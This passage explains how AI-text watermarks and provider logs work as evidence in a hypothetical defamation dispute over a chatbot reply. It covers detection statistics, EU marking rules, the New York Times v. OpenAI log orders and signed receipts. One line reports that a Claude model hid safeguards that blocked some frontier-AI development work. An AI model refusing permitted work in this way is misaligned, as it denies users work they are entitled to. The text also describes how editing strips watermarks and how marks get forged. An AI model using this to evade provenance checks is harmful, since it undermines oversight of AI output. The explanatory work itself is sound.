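Recomputing Reeve's reply requires the prompt, the weights and usually the seed. A watermark ties each of the model's word choices to a secret key and the few words before it, so anyone with the key can test the text without the prompt or the model. A watermark can distinguish a model from its imitators much better than style can. But it normally identifies the provider rather than the model version, and it is poor evidence of who supplied the ideas.

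### Green lists

The simplest kind of watermark makes the model favour certain words. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, describe the procedure. Before the model picks each token, the software uses the key to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the logit of every green token. If the green tokens had a combined probability of p, they now have

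p′ = p e^δ / (p e^δ + 1 − p).

When the green tokens have a combined probability p of 0.5, a δ of 0.62 raises it to 0.65. Readers see no pattern, because the green and red lists also depend on the preceding tokens and change at every step. For example, "took" might be green after "Lind" and red after "treasurer".

The detector rebuilds each list from the key and the text, then counts the green tokens. In unmarked text, each token should be green with probability γ, the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The test measures how far the count is above that expectation:

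z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ)).

Here g is the number of green tokens and T is the number of tokens tested, not the temperature as in earlier formulas. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a 200-token text contains 130 green tokens. Unmarked text would contain about 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07, so z = 30/7.07 = 4.24. Unmarked text scores that high about 1.1 times in 100,000.

That figure is a false-alarm rate, not a likelihood ratio. If marked text is 65% green on average, the likelihood ratio for finding 130 green tokens out of 200 is 1.3¹³⁰ × 0.7⁷⁰, or about 9,300. An advocate who presented the false-alarm rate as odds of "90,000 to 1" would exaggerate the evidence nearly tenfold, even before accounting for the prior odds.

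### SynthID-Text's tournament

Raising the green logits slightly changes what the model tends to write. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, can avoid this by changing only the source of the randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) traces the idea to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In Aaronson's scheme, the key supplies the Gumbel random numbers used to pick each token. One drawback is that the same prompt tends to give the same reply.

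SynthID-Text keeps some ordinary randomness by holding a tournament for each token:

1. The model calculates its usual probabilities, and the software draws several candidates from them. The same token can appear more than once.
2. The key and the last few tokens give every candidate a pseudorandom score, called a g-value, for each layer of the tournament. In a simple version, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
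3. The candidates meet in pairs. The one with the higher g-value goes through, and a random choice breaks ties.
4. The winners meet in the next layer, which has its own g-values, until one token is left.

Suppose Corvid has written "In 2019 Lind" and the software draws "stole", "took", "stole" and "joined". In the first layer, "took" has a g-value of 1 and the other words have 0, so "took" beats the first "stole". The second "stole" ties with "joined" and happens to win. In the second layer, "stole" has a g-value of 1 and "took" has 0, so Corvid writes "stole".

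For a single layer with two candidates, the probability of token w becomes

p′(w) = p(w) [1 + g(w) − q],

where q is the combined probability of all tokens with a g-value of 1. In the first section's example, the probabilities were 57% for "stole", 35% for "took" and 8% for "joined". If only "took" has a g-value of 1, its probability rises to 58% and that of "stole" falls to 37%. Another key might favour "stole" instead. Averaged over all possible keys, g(w) and q are both one half, so each token keeps its original probability.

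Nemecek and colleagues note that SynthID-Text also has a stronger setting that distorts the probabilities. According to *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on the research group blog Blopig, Anthropic has not disclosed which settings it uses.

To test a text, the detector recalculates the g-values of its tokens in every layer and takes their average, ḡ. Unmarked text should average one half. Blopig gives the test as

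z = (ḡ − ½) / √(1/(4mn)),

where m is the number of layers and n is the number of tokens.

### What weakens the signal

A watermark needs choices to work with. In a tournament with one layer, the expected g-value of the chosen token is

½ + ¼ (1 − Σ p(w)²).

When one token has nearly all the probability, the sum is close to 1 and the expected g-value is almost the same as in unmarked text. For the three continuations of "In 2019 Lind", the sum is 0.45 and the expected g-value is 0.64. In a 400-token paragraph, the expected z would be about 5.5 if the sum were 0.45 for every token, but only 1 if the sum averaged 0.9.

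Anthropic expects a watermark to be weaker in factual passages and code, where there is less choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", for example, only "Mathematica" is right. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models and found that detection on code was close to chance.

Length matters because z grows with the square root of the number of tokens. This table shows the expected result when half the vocabulary is green and 65% of the tokens in the text are green.

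| Tokens | Expected z | Chance that unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.1 | 1 in 60 |
| 200 | 4.2 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 400 | 6.0 | 1 in a billion |

These probabilities assume that each token is independent evidence, which is wrong for repeated phrases. Suppose an unmarked 200-token text uses the same ten-token phrase five times, and eight of the ten tokens happen to be green. The detector counts 40 green tokens out of those 50. If half of the other 150 are green, z is 2.1, which looks like moderately good evidence of a mark. Counting the phrase only once reduces z to 0.5. A detector should therefore skip any token that it has already scored after the same preceding words.

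Editing weakens a watermark by more than the share of words changed. If the green list depends on the previous four tokens, a token keeps the mark only if it and those four are all unchanged. When an editor changes a quarter of the tokens at random, only 0.75⁵ of the positions, or 24%, remain intact. For a 400-token text, the expected z falls from 6.0 to 1.4. Nemecek and colleagues mention a variant that uses the same green list throughout. Its expected z in this example would be 4.5, but a fixed list is easier for outsiders to work out.

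Finally, testing many documents produces more false alarms, as it did for the university's classifier. The Decoder (2024) reports that OpenAI raised this concern about an earlier watermark that it developed but did not release.

### The European rules

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text in a form that machines can detect. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, with an exception for "very short text", according to Information Age, an Australian technology publication.

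The law does not spell out a method. On 10 June, the European Commission announced a voluntary code of practical steps (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). One section covers companies that offer generative AI, and the other covers those that use it, who must visibly label deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). About 190 organisations had signed by August, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

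Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes the marking that signatories commit to as "multi-layered". One layer is digitally signed metadata, information attached to a file. Metadata would not help Lind, because it is lost in a screenshot. Another layer is the watermark, a pattern in the words. It survives as long as the words are legible, so it is the layer that matters for ordinary chat replies. Signatories also commit to providing a way to detect their marks.

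Systems already on the market in August had more time to comply. Timewell (2026), an online guide to AI watermarks, gives 2 December 2026 as the end of this grace period. If that is right, Halden had no duty under Article 50(2) to mark Corvid's text in March, and an older chatbot could lawfully have produced unmarked text throughout the autumn.

### Which services mark their text

By early December 2026, three large providers had announced text watermarks, but they differed greatly in what they marked and who could check for the watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes the company's current coverage. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* announces its plans, and *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports the details. Axios' *Google devises new watermark for AI-made text* (2024) covers Google's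 launch.

| Provider | Text that carries a mark | Start | Who can test text | Published detection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output of supported Claude models worldwide, including through cloud partners | August 2026 for new models, later for older ones | Eligible organisations, in a private preview | None |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, and API text anywhere if the customer opts in | October 2026 | Approved researchers and expert organisations | About 80% at 200 tokens and 95% at 400 |
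| Google | Text from the Gemini app and website | May 2024 | No public detector for text | None for the live service |

Anthropic's list of supported models now goes back to Claude Opus 3. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable when a developer changes the temperature, top-k or top-p setting. The list does not give the date marking began for each older model. An expert would need that date to interpret a negative result on, say, a text that Claude Opus 4.8 might have written in September.

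The groups eligible for Anthropic's preview include regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers. Lind could not use the detector directly, but an independent expert might get access.

OpenAI opened its API option on 5 October and said it would begin marking text in the EU over the following weeks, but it did not specify which text was "eligible". On 6 November, Timewell still could not confirm that the mark had reached individual users. A ChatGPT reply from October or November may therefore be unmarked even if the user was in the EU.

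OpenAI's detection rates are for psychology text, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. Detection rates were "substantially lower" where the model had less choice of words, as in mathematics. Rijo reports that the detection rate dropped to 17% after 25% of the words had changed.

Its watermark, textGrain, works differently from SynthID-Text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, explain that it sorts the vocabulary into blocks and uses the key to shift probability between them. A limit called the entropy budget caps how much of the model's ordinary randomness the key can replace. For each token t, the detector calculates a number Yₜ, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in unmarked text and tends to be higher in marked text. It then adds up

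S = −Σ log(1 − Yₜ).

In unmarked text, each term has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A 400-token text should therefore score about 400, with a standard deviation of 20, so a score of 460 would be three standard deviations above the average.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that heavy editing can hide textGrain's mark in conditions where an ideal detector would still find Aaronson's. Their result concerns very long texts, but a 10,000-token text in which the model's first choice always had a probability of 99% gives a rough idea of the difference. Ignoring constant factors, Aaronson's mark would be detectable if about a tenth of the marked tokens survived, while textGrain's would be detectable only if almost all of them did. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also showed that a scheme can preserve as much randomness as textGrain without this weakness.

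OpenAI says textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo notes that OpenAI published no figures for the comparison. Both findings could be true, because few ordinary replies are that predictable or that heavily edited.

Google has the longest record of watermarking generated text. Its published evaluation of nearly 20 million live Gemini responses compared users' ratings of marked and unmarked replies, but did not give an error rate for the live detector that a court could use. According to Google DeepMind's page *Google SynthID*, anyone can now check an image, video or audio file for a watermark, but the page does not mention checking text.

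### What a detected mark proves

A watermark is evidence that a particular key was used. If Halden used one key for every Corvid model, finding the watermark would support the claim that the text came from one of Halden's models, but would not show which one. Claude's watermark also appears in text generated through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so it does not show which company's service the user used.

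A separate key for each model version would support a more exact claim. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a provider could even give each customer a key and identify the customer by which key matched. Anthropic says its mark carries nothing that identifies a user, organisation or chat, but outsiders can't check this, because text marked with customers' keys would look no different.

A strong mark is also evidence that the model chose the words rather than copying dictation. Copying leaves almost no choices for the key to influence, so a paragraph Reeve dictated to Corvid should carry little or no mark. Anthropic makes the same point about light proofreading, where the mark can only be in "the handful of corrections".

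Translation is different, because the model chooses every word of the new version. If Reeve wrote the accusation in Swedish and a marked version of Corvid translated it, the English paragraph would still carry a full-strength mark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release that people drafted could acquire the mark when Claude translates or cleans it up. Anthropic accepts that its detector cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* therefore advises authors who use AI to document how they used it.

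A watermark also doesn't prove that the model wrote every word. Suppose Corvid wrote a 400-token paragraph about Lind with 260 green tokens, and Reeve then changed five words so that it accused Lind of theft. If all five had been green and became red, and the 20 tokens after them lost their mark, z would fall from 6.0 to about 5.2. The detector would still find an extremely strong watermark, even though Reeve wrote the accusation.

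OpenAI's published rates show how strong its detector's verdicts are as evidence when the alternative is unmarked text, provided that the text would certainly have carried a watermark if ChatGPT had written it and that the false-alarm rate really is 1%.

| Text | Mark found | No mark found |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | Multiplies the odds by 80 | Divides the odds by 5 |
| 400 tokens | Multiplies the odds by 95 | Divides the odds by 20 |
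| After 25% of the words have changed | Multiplies the odds by 17 | Divides the odds by 1.2 |

In most cases, an absent mark proves little. The negative result for 400 tokens looks useful only because of the assumption that all of ChatGPT's text carries a mark. If only half of it did, the same result would divide the odds by 1.9. An investigator will often have to guess that share, because OpenAI marks text by default only in the EU, and only some of it there. Paraphrasing, translation by another model and the use of an older version can also explain a missing mark.

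A mark can also help to date a text. Suppose Halden started marking Corvid's output in August 2026. The Lind paragraph should then have no mark, whoever wrote it, because Reeve dates it to 12 March. If the detector found a strong mark, either Reeve's date would be wrong or the result would be a false alarm. If somebody had archived a copy of the screenshot in April, the result would have to be a false alarm, unless Halden had been testing the watermark before announcing it.

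### Forged marks and possible defences

Researchers have forged watermarks in experiments, so a detected watermark cannot by itself prove that the provider's model produced the text. Several defences against forgery exist, but each has a drawback.

A tamper-evident mark stops matching when somebody changes the text. A provider can build one by hiding a digital signature in the word choices. The provider creates the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with a public one. This would expose Reeve's five changed words. The signature would also break if an honest person made a small mistake while retyping the screenshot, so a broken signature would not prove dishonesty.

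Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, conclude that no cryptographic method is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once. *DHMark* (2026) proposes a public-key watermark and claims only that detection shows a text contains evidence authorised by the provider, not that the whole document is unaltered. A provider could combine a mark that survives editing with one that doesn't. Finding both in a text would be much better evidence than finding only the first.

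Another defence is to choose among several keys at random. This makes the pattern harder to learn, because an outsider who collects marked texts sees a mixture of patterns. The detector must try each key, which creates more chances of a false alarm. With 100 keys and a false-alarm rate of 1.1 in 100,000 per key, the overall rate could be as high as about 1 in 900. A provider that uses many keys therefore needs a stricter threshold, and will miss more short texts.

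Time-binding marks, such as TimeMark, make the time of generation part of the pattern. In a simple version, Halden would create a new key every day, and a genuine reply from 12 March would match only that day's key. An outsider could not easily give a November text a March date, but Halden could if it still had the March key, just as it could backdate a log. The date would be more convincing if an independent body held the keys and released each one only on its day.

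### Marks that pass to other models

Distillation can pass on a watermark as well as a style. If certain words follow certain others unusually often in watermarked text, a model trained on enough of it may learn some of the same patterns. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues call this "radioactivity" in *Watermarking makes language models radioactive*, which *TextSeal2* (2026) cites.

A faint inherited watermark would rarely change the result of a test on a single paragraph. Suppose 51% of a student model's tokens are green under Corvid's key, compared with 50% for unrelated text. The expected z for 400 tokens is 0.4. Reaching 4.24 takes about 45,000 tokens, which are easy to collect from a chatbot that is still running. Halden could therefore use the key to investigate whether a rival had trained a model on Corvid's output, even though it could not reliably use the same test to tell which of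 the two models wrote a single reply.

A stronger inherited mark would be a problem for attribution. At 58% green, a 400-token reply from the student would have an expected z of 3.2, well above the 2.3 threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. A fixed green list is probably easiest to inherit, because the student only has to learn to favour the same words everywhere.

An expert should run the watermark detector on several hundred replies from each suspected imitator. If it finds Corvid's watermark in 20% of one imitator's replies and 95% of Corvid's own, then a detection favors Corvid over that imitator by a likelihood ratio of less than 5. The provider's false-alarm rate for human writing does not measure how often the detector flags an imitator's text.

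### Only the key holder can run the test

Anyone can run a style classifier on the Lind paragraph, but a watermark test needs a key that only Halden has. If Halden's detector finds no mark, Lind cannot independently check whether Halden used the right key, threshold and text.

Nemecek and colleagues consider this lack of verification the main failure of current watermarking policy. They want providers to disclose their configurations and release matched outputs with and without the mark, and accredited auditors to check how providers manage keys. Those reforms would also help courts apply *Daubert*, because most deployed systems have no public figures for the detector's error rate and no public standards for its use.

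A yes-or-no answer from a watermark detector leaves out the strength of the evidence. According to Rijo, OpenAI's detector reports only whether it found an OpenAI watermark. At a 1% threshold, scores of 2.4 and 6.0 would both produce a "yes", although unmarked text scores above 2.4 about one time in 120 and above 6.0 about one time in a billion. An expert should ask for the score, the number of tokens tested, the threshold, and the dates on which the provider used the key.

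Publishing the key would let everyone run the test, but it would also help people who want to remove or imitate the mark. Milis and colleagues propose splitting the watermark between two keys, one that the provider releases for public detection and one that it keeps private. Somebody who uses the public detector to remove the mark can still miss the private part, which the provider can check. Milis and colleagues describe the extra risk as "real but bounded" and do not claim that the public part is impossible to forge. In a dispute, the public test could be a reason to demand the private one.

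Others can also check Halden's work without seeing its key. *DHMark* describes PVMark, which uses zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic proofs that keep secret inputs hidden. Halden could use one to prove that it had run the agreed detector on the Lind paragraph. It would also have to show that the key was the one Corvid used on the relevant date, for example by committing to the key publicly in advance.

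A blind test would be easier to arrange for watermarks than for style detectors. A court-appointed expert could mix the Lind paragraph with 300 unmarked texts and 300 from a marked version of Corvid, then have Halden score them all. If Halden's detector flagged none of the unmarked texts, its false-alarm rate on that kind of material would probably be below 1%. If it also missed most of the marked texts, a negative result on the Lind paragraph would not be useful evidence.

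## Provider records and signed receipts

A watermark can show that somebody used Halden's key, but proving that Corvid returned the paragraph to Reeve's account on 12 March requires a record made at the time. A complete and trustworthy record would settle most of Lind's case. But Halden, one of the parties Lind may sue, writes the record, decides how long to keep it and runs the search for it.

### What a record must contain

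A log entry that says only "Corvid, 12 March, 402 tokens" proves very little. Each missing field leaves a different claim unproved.

| Field | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| Exact output | Every level of claim, because nothing ties the record to the disputed paragraph |
| User's messages | The claim that Corvid made up the accusation, since Reeve may have dictated it |
| Hidden instructions, memories, files and search results | The same claim, if the accusation came from one of these, and any exact recomputation |
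| Version and settings | The exact version, and perhaps the family if Halden runs several under one name |
| Seed | Token-by-token recomputation, though a reliable log can prove the session without it |
| Account | The recorded session, because another user may have received the reply |
| Time | The recorded session, and the exact version if the log gives only an alias |
| Routing and filtering | The exact version, if another model answered, and sometimes the wording the user saw |

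Users often can't see routing or filtering. Claude Fable 5 had safeguards against some work on developing frontier language models, and these were at first invisible. Anthropic later told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make them visible. Until then, a user's copy of a chat would not have shown that one of these safeguards had been triggered.

A good record therefore includes both the text the model produced and the text the user was shown. Suppose Corvid wrote that the accusation against Lind was unconfirmed, and a filter removed that sentence. The screenshot would be genuine, but the model would have written something less damaging.

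An account record also doesn't prove who used the account. Somebody else may have used Reeve's phone, so the login time, device and network address are worth keeping too.

### How long providers keep chats

If Halden has no log, it may have deleted one. Logging is optional even under the EU's code of practice on marking AI content, and providers' terms differ. This table gives three large providers' consumer terms as of late 2025.

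| Service | Saved chats | Temporary chats | Copies that may last longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Chats needed for legal or security reasons |
| Claude | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | About 30 days | Up to five years if the user allows training, up to two years if flagged for a policy violation |
| Gemini | 18 months by default, which the user can change | Up to 72 hours | Up to three years if a human reviewer has seen the chat |

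Companies revise these terms, so an investigator needs the ones in force on the date of the chat, along with any later changes.

Some business customers arrange for the provider to keep nothing. Willison quotes OpenAI telling users of its Zero Data Retention service that "we never retain the prompts you send or the answers we return". If Reeve had reached Corvid through another company's app on similar terms, that company might have the only log.

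Keeping records only briefly can prevent anyone from examining a system. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, by Cen, Ismael and Zheng, describes a Canadian visa case, *Mehrara*, about software that summarises applications for immigration officers. The software's spreadsheets lasted only a day, and the applicant never got to see them.

### From the server to the court

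Lind's lawyers should write to Halden on the day they see the screenshot. If Reeve deleted the chat on 12 March and Halden erases deleted chats after 30 days, the letter has to arrive by 11 April. It should identify the text, account, product and dates, and ask Halden to preserve the March weights, system prompts and routing logs as well as the chat.

In American courts, a company that expects a lawsuit must suspend its routine deletion of relevant evidence. If it loses electronic records it should have kept, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge order measures to repair the harm. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the lost records were unfavourable only after finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of them. Forgetting to switch off automatic deletion would not normally meet that test.

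A letter may stop Halden from deleting a customer's chat, but Halden will probably refuse to hand it over without legal process. If Lind has sued Halden, a formal request for documents is enough. If Halden is not a party to the case, an American lawyer could try a subpoena, and an English lawyer could seek a Norwich Pharmacal order, which requires a company mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing to disclose information. American privacy law may prevent some providers from disclosing the contents of messages in a civil case, so it could be easier to make Reeve download the chat.

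Halden should export the original entry with every field, and whoever exports it should hash the file immediately. A custody log then records who held the file and when. If the hash still matches at trial, the court has the same file that left Halden's server.

The record must also pass Rule 901's low threshold for authenticity. This does not require a witness in court, since Rule 902 accepts a written certificate from a qualified person for routine business records, records from a reliable electronic process, and copies whose hash matches the original. To be admitted despite the rule against hearsay, a business record must come from a regular practice and date from around the time of the event. The log entry from 12 March would normally qualify, but a report that Halden's lawyers prepared in November to explain a missing log would not.

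### The log orders in *New York Times v. OpenAI*

The copyright case over Exhibit J led to a long dispute about ChatGPT's logs, which the publishers wanted to search for copies of their articles. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep all the logs. She asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted, but months later OpenAI still had not said that it would. Wang's *Order* (2025), issued on 13 May, required the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". This applied even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

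The preservation order could not recover chats that were already gone, and zero-retention services had nothing to preserve. It stopped applying to new chats on 26 September. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep the logs it had set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to continue preserving logs for accounts linked to a list of website domains. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) confirms that it no longer has to keep new chats indefinitely. By March 2026, a deleted ChatGPT conversation would usually have disappeared on the normal schedule.

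The publishers also wanted copies of the logs. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, they first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The News Plaintiffs (2026), a group that includes the Times and the Daily News, say they originally requested 120 million. They accepted 20 million as a first step. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes these as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding conversations from business, education and API customers. The law firm Anderson Kill adds that the sample left out temporary and deleted chats.

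OpenAI then proposed searching for conversations that involved the publishers instead of handing over the whole sample. Wang rejected this, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Stein found that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). OpenAI (2025) also opposed a separate order in which Wang extended access to the plaintiffs in a related class action.

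OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, and Wang called the data "unusable". A less redacted version followed in January. On 9 March 2026 she ordered the company to produce 88 million more logs, all from before it installed a filter to block copying of protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, call these conversations "recently discovered".

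In July the publishers asked for sanctions. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of chats, compressed tens of billions more so that nobody could search them, and replaced over 1.7 million of the chats chosen for the sample. They also accuse OpenAI of hiding its ability to search its logs. In May 2025 an OpenAI witness declared that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of output logs for specific content. The publishers say the same witness admitted in April 2026 that OpenAI could search such logs. They also say OpenAI had searched its API logs for the Exhibit J examples soon after the Times sued.

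These are one side's allegations. The Associated Press reported the motion on the day it was filed, before OpenAI had commented (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). In August, OpenAI responded by accusing the publishers of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). As of 2 November, the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). OpenAI's public timeline of the lawsuit, which runs to 30 October, doesn't mention the sanctions motion or a decision on it.

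Whoever is right, if Halden says it cannot search its logs, Lind's lawyers should ask an engineer under oath which searches the company has already run for its own purposes.

### Searching stored outputs

The simplest search looks for the disputed text in the stored replies, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and spacing, but it fails if even one word has been changed. A less strict search splits the text into overlapping runs of words and counts how many of them appear in each stored reply.

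A 300-word paragraph has 295 six-word runs. If Reeve changed five widely spaced words, each change would break six runs, and 265 runs, or 90%, would remain intact. But replacing every sixth word would leave none intact. In the Times case, the method for finding articles in OpenAI's training data combines six-word runs with web addresses. Cen and colleagues warn that this method could miss paraphrases and short quotations.

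Searching by meaning catches more paraphrases. In a 2023 experiment, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues stored 15 million model outputs and searched them using paraphrased versions. The search detected 80% to 97% of the paraphrases, depending on the setting, and falsely flagged 1% of human texts. That false-alarm rate is weak evidence of how well the search handles the harder problem of distinguishing an edited copy of one reply from a different reply to the same question.

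Suppose the best match in Halden's logs shares 120 of the 295 runs with the Lind paragraph. This reply could be the original of a heavily edited screenshot, or an answer that Corvid gave to somebody else. The expert can measure how many runs unrelated replies to similar questions usually share, and set a threshold before seeing the results. If a reply above the threshold comes from Reeve's account on 12 March, it is much more likely to be the original.

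An exact match needs checking too, because hundreds of people may have pasted the paragraph into Corvid after the screenshot spread to ask whether it was true. The expert should search prompts and replies separately and look for the earliest copy. If the paragraph first appears in a reply to Reeve on 12 March, and not in anything Reeve had typed or Corvid had retrieved, that is excellent evidence that Corvid wrote it. A reply from April that contains the paragraph is probably quoting the screenshot.

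The size of a provider's logs is not a good reason to avoid searching them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a two-stage search that Anthropic ran to find models that had reached the open internet.

Privacy is a better objection, because a search for "Anna Lind" across all accounts would return questions from Lind's friends, employers and perhaps enemies, and some about other people with the same name. Halden could start with Reeve's account for the days around 12 March. If that failed, an independent expert could supervise a wider search for the paragraph rather than her name, and disclose only close matches. Wang rejected a search-only arrangement in the Times case, but the publishers there wanted to study how ChatGPT used their work in general, while Lind needs to find one paragraph.

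### When "no match found" means something

A failed search is evidence against Reeve only if it would probably have found a genuine reply. Let c be the chance that a genuine reply would be in the data Halden searched, and d the chance that the search would find it there. If the screenshot is a fake, the search will almost certainly find nothing. The likelihood ratio for "no match" is therefore about

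LR = 1 − cd.

The next table takes d as 98%. The values of c are illustrative.

| What Halden searched | c | Effect on the odds that Corvid wrote the text |
|---|---|---|
| Every relevant product, region and date, with deletion switched off in time | 99% | Divides them by 34 |
| Saved chats only, when half of such chats are no longer saved | 50% | Divides them by 2 |
| A random sample of one chat in 1,000 | 0.1% | Almost none |

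The third row shows roughly what a search of 20 million chats would achieve if the provider had held 20 billion. Such a sample is useful instead for finding examples of rare behavior. If ChatGPT did something once in a million chats, 20 million chats would contain about 20 examples.

The search must cover the type of chat Reeve may have used. A search of 99% of all Corvid chats would miss Reeve's if it was a temporary chat and the missing 1% contains all of those. The expert should ask about each app, API, business service and cloud partner that offers Corvid, and about logs that Halden stores separately by region. The search should also include a day or two before and after 12 March, since servers may record times in another time zone.

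The expert can test the search before relying on it. Fifty people who still have Corvid chats from March could each supply one reply, with some words changed. If Halden finds 49 of the replies without being told which accounts they came from, d is probably high. Since all 50 chats survived, the test does not measure how many others Halden deleted.

### Screenshots, share links and exports

If Halden has no log, Reeve's own copies may be the only evidence left. A screenshot is the weakest kind, because Reeve could have edited the web page first. A screen recording that shows Reeve opening the chat from the account's history is harder to fake, but it is still a file that Reeve made.

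A share link is better because the text comes from Halden's server, so editing a page on Reeve's computer won't change what the expert sees. The shared page may still leave out saved memories, custom instructions and earlier versions of a question that Reeve rewrote. It may also disappear if Reeve deletes the chat, so the expert should save a copy immediately.

An account export can contain the whole conversation in a structured file, often with times and model names. Once Reeve has downloaded the file, anyone can edit it in a text editor, for example by changing "took" to "stole". The expert should therefore watch Reeve request the export, obtain the file directly from Halden and hash it before Reeve handles it. If an export obtained this way contains a chat that Halden says never existed, Halden has to explain how the chat got into a file from its own server.

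### How a signed receipt works

Suppose that Halden had sent a signed receipt with every reply. Its software would first combine the fields of the record and compute a hash:

h = H(prompt, output, version, settings, seed, account, time, r).

SHA-256, a common hash function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same code. The last item, r, is a random number stored with the record. Without r, somebody who had the hash and most of the record could guess the missing part and check each guess against the hash.

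Halden then signs h with its private key. If Reeve produces a valid receipt with the original record, Halden cannot credibly deny having signed the receipt unless somebody has stolen the key.

A signature alone does not stop Halden from backdating a record. An independent timestamping service prevents this by signing h together with the time it received h. The service never sees the chat. Halden also doesn't need to send a request for every reply. It can hash the day's codes together in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, until one code remains, and send only that one. With about a million replies, 20 extra codes are enough to show that a particular receipt was included in the day's final code.

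A timestamp shows that the record existed by a certain time, though it could be older. To show that it isn't older, the software can include in the record a value nobody could have known in advance, such as that morning's closing share prices in Tokyo.

Alves and colleagues also include the model's identifier and the processor type in EigenAI's receipts. A timestamp is optional, so a court should check for one. The client also signs the request, which makes it hard for an operator to invent a prompt and blame a user, as long as the user alone controls the key. Their request format can include a code that commits the parties to any documents or tool results in the prompt. Halden could use the same technique in March to commit to its system prompt while keeping it secret unless a court ordered disclosure.

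A record can pass all of these checks and still be false. This would happen if Halden's software recorded the wrong model, or if an employee entered a false prompt before signing. Replaying the logged output on the March weights could show that the recorded model was wrong, but not that the account name was false. Signatures also don't reveal which records a provider left out. Numbering the receipts in order would help, because a deleted entry would leave a gap.

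A hash covers every character, including spaces and line breaks, so a paragraph retyped from a screenshot will almost certainly fail to match. Reeve would need to have kept the original data along with the receipt.

### The provider as an interested witness

Halden has an interest in saying that it has no log. Cen and colleagues use the phrase "privatization of proof" for disputes in which private companies control the key evidence. They list seven advantages that AI companies usually have over the people challenging them: access to models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. This can create a Catch-22 in which a claimant needs details that only the company has to justify a request for evidence, but the company need not provide them until the request is justified.

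A company's published evidence about itself does not solve this problem. Cen and colleagues compare two cases about TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program. In 2015 a California court refused a defendant access to its source code, partly because published studies supported the program. In 2021 a New Jersey court granted access in *State v. Pickett*, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies.

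Cen and colleagues propose a test for such requests. A request fails the first step if the claimant could already prove the case, or could not prove it even with all the access the company has. The next step divides the benefit of the requested access, measured by what the claimant would otherwise have to spend, by the company's monetary risk from granting it. This ratio must be at least as high as the ratio for the minimum access needed to reproduce the problem.

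Suppose a supervised search of Reeve's account would save Lind $100,000 and expose Halden to a risk of $5,000, a benefit-to-risk ratio of 20. Access to every Corvid chat from March might save Lind $150,000 but carry a risk of $3 million, a ratio of 0.05. If the search of Reeve's account is the minimum that Lind needs, the wider request fails.

The test is a sensible way to narrow a request, but it works poorly when logs are missing. If Halden has erased the only record, Lind could not prove the case even with Halden's access, so Halden's own deletion makes the request fail at the first step. A court would need the separate rules on lost evidence. The benefit is also hard to state in dollars, because no amount of spending can recreate a private log. The test counts users' privacy only to the extent that exposing it would cost Halden money.

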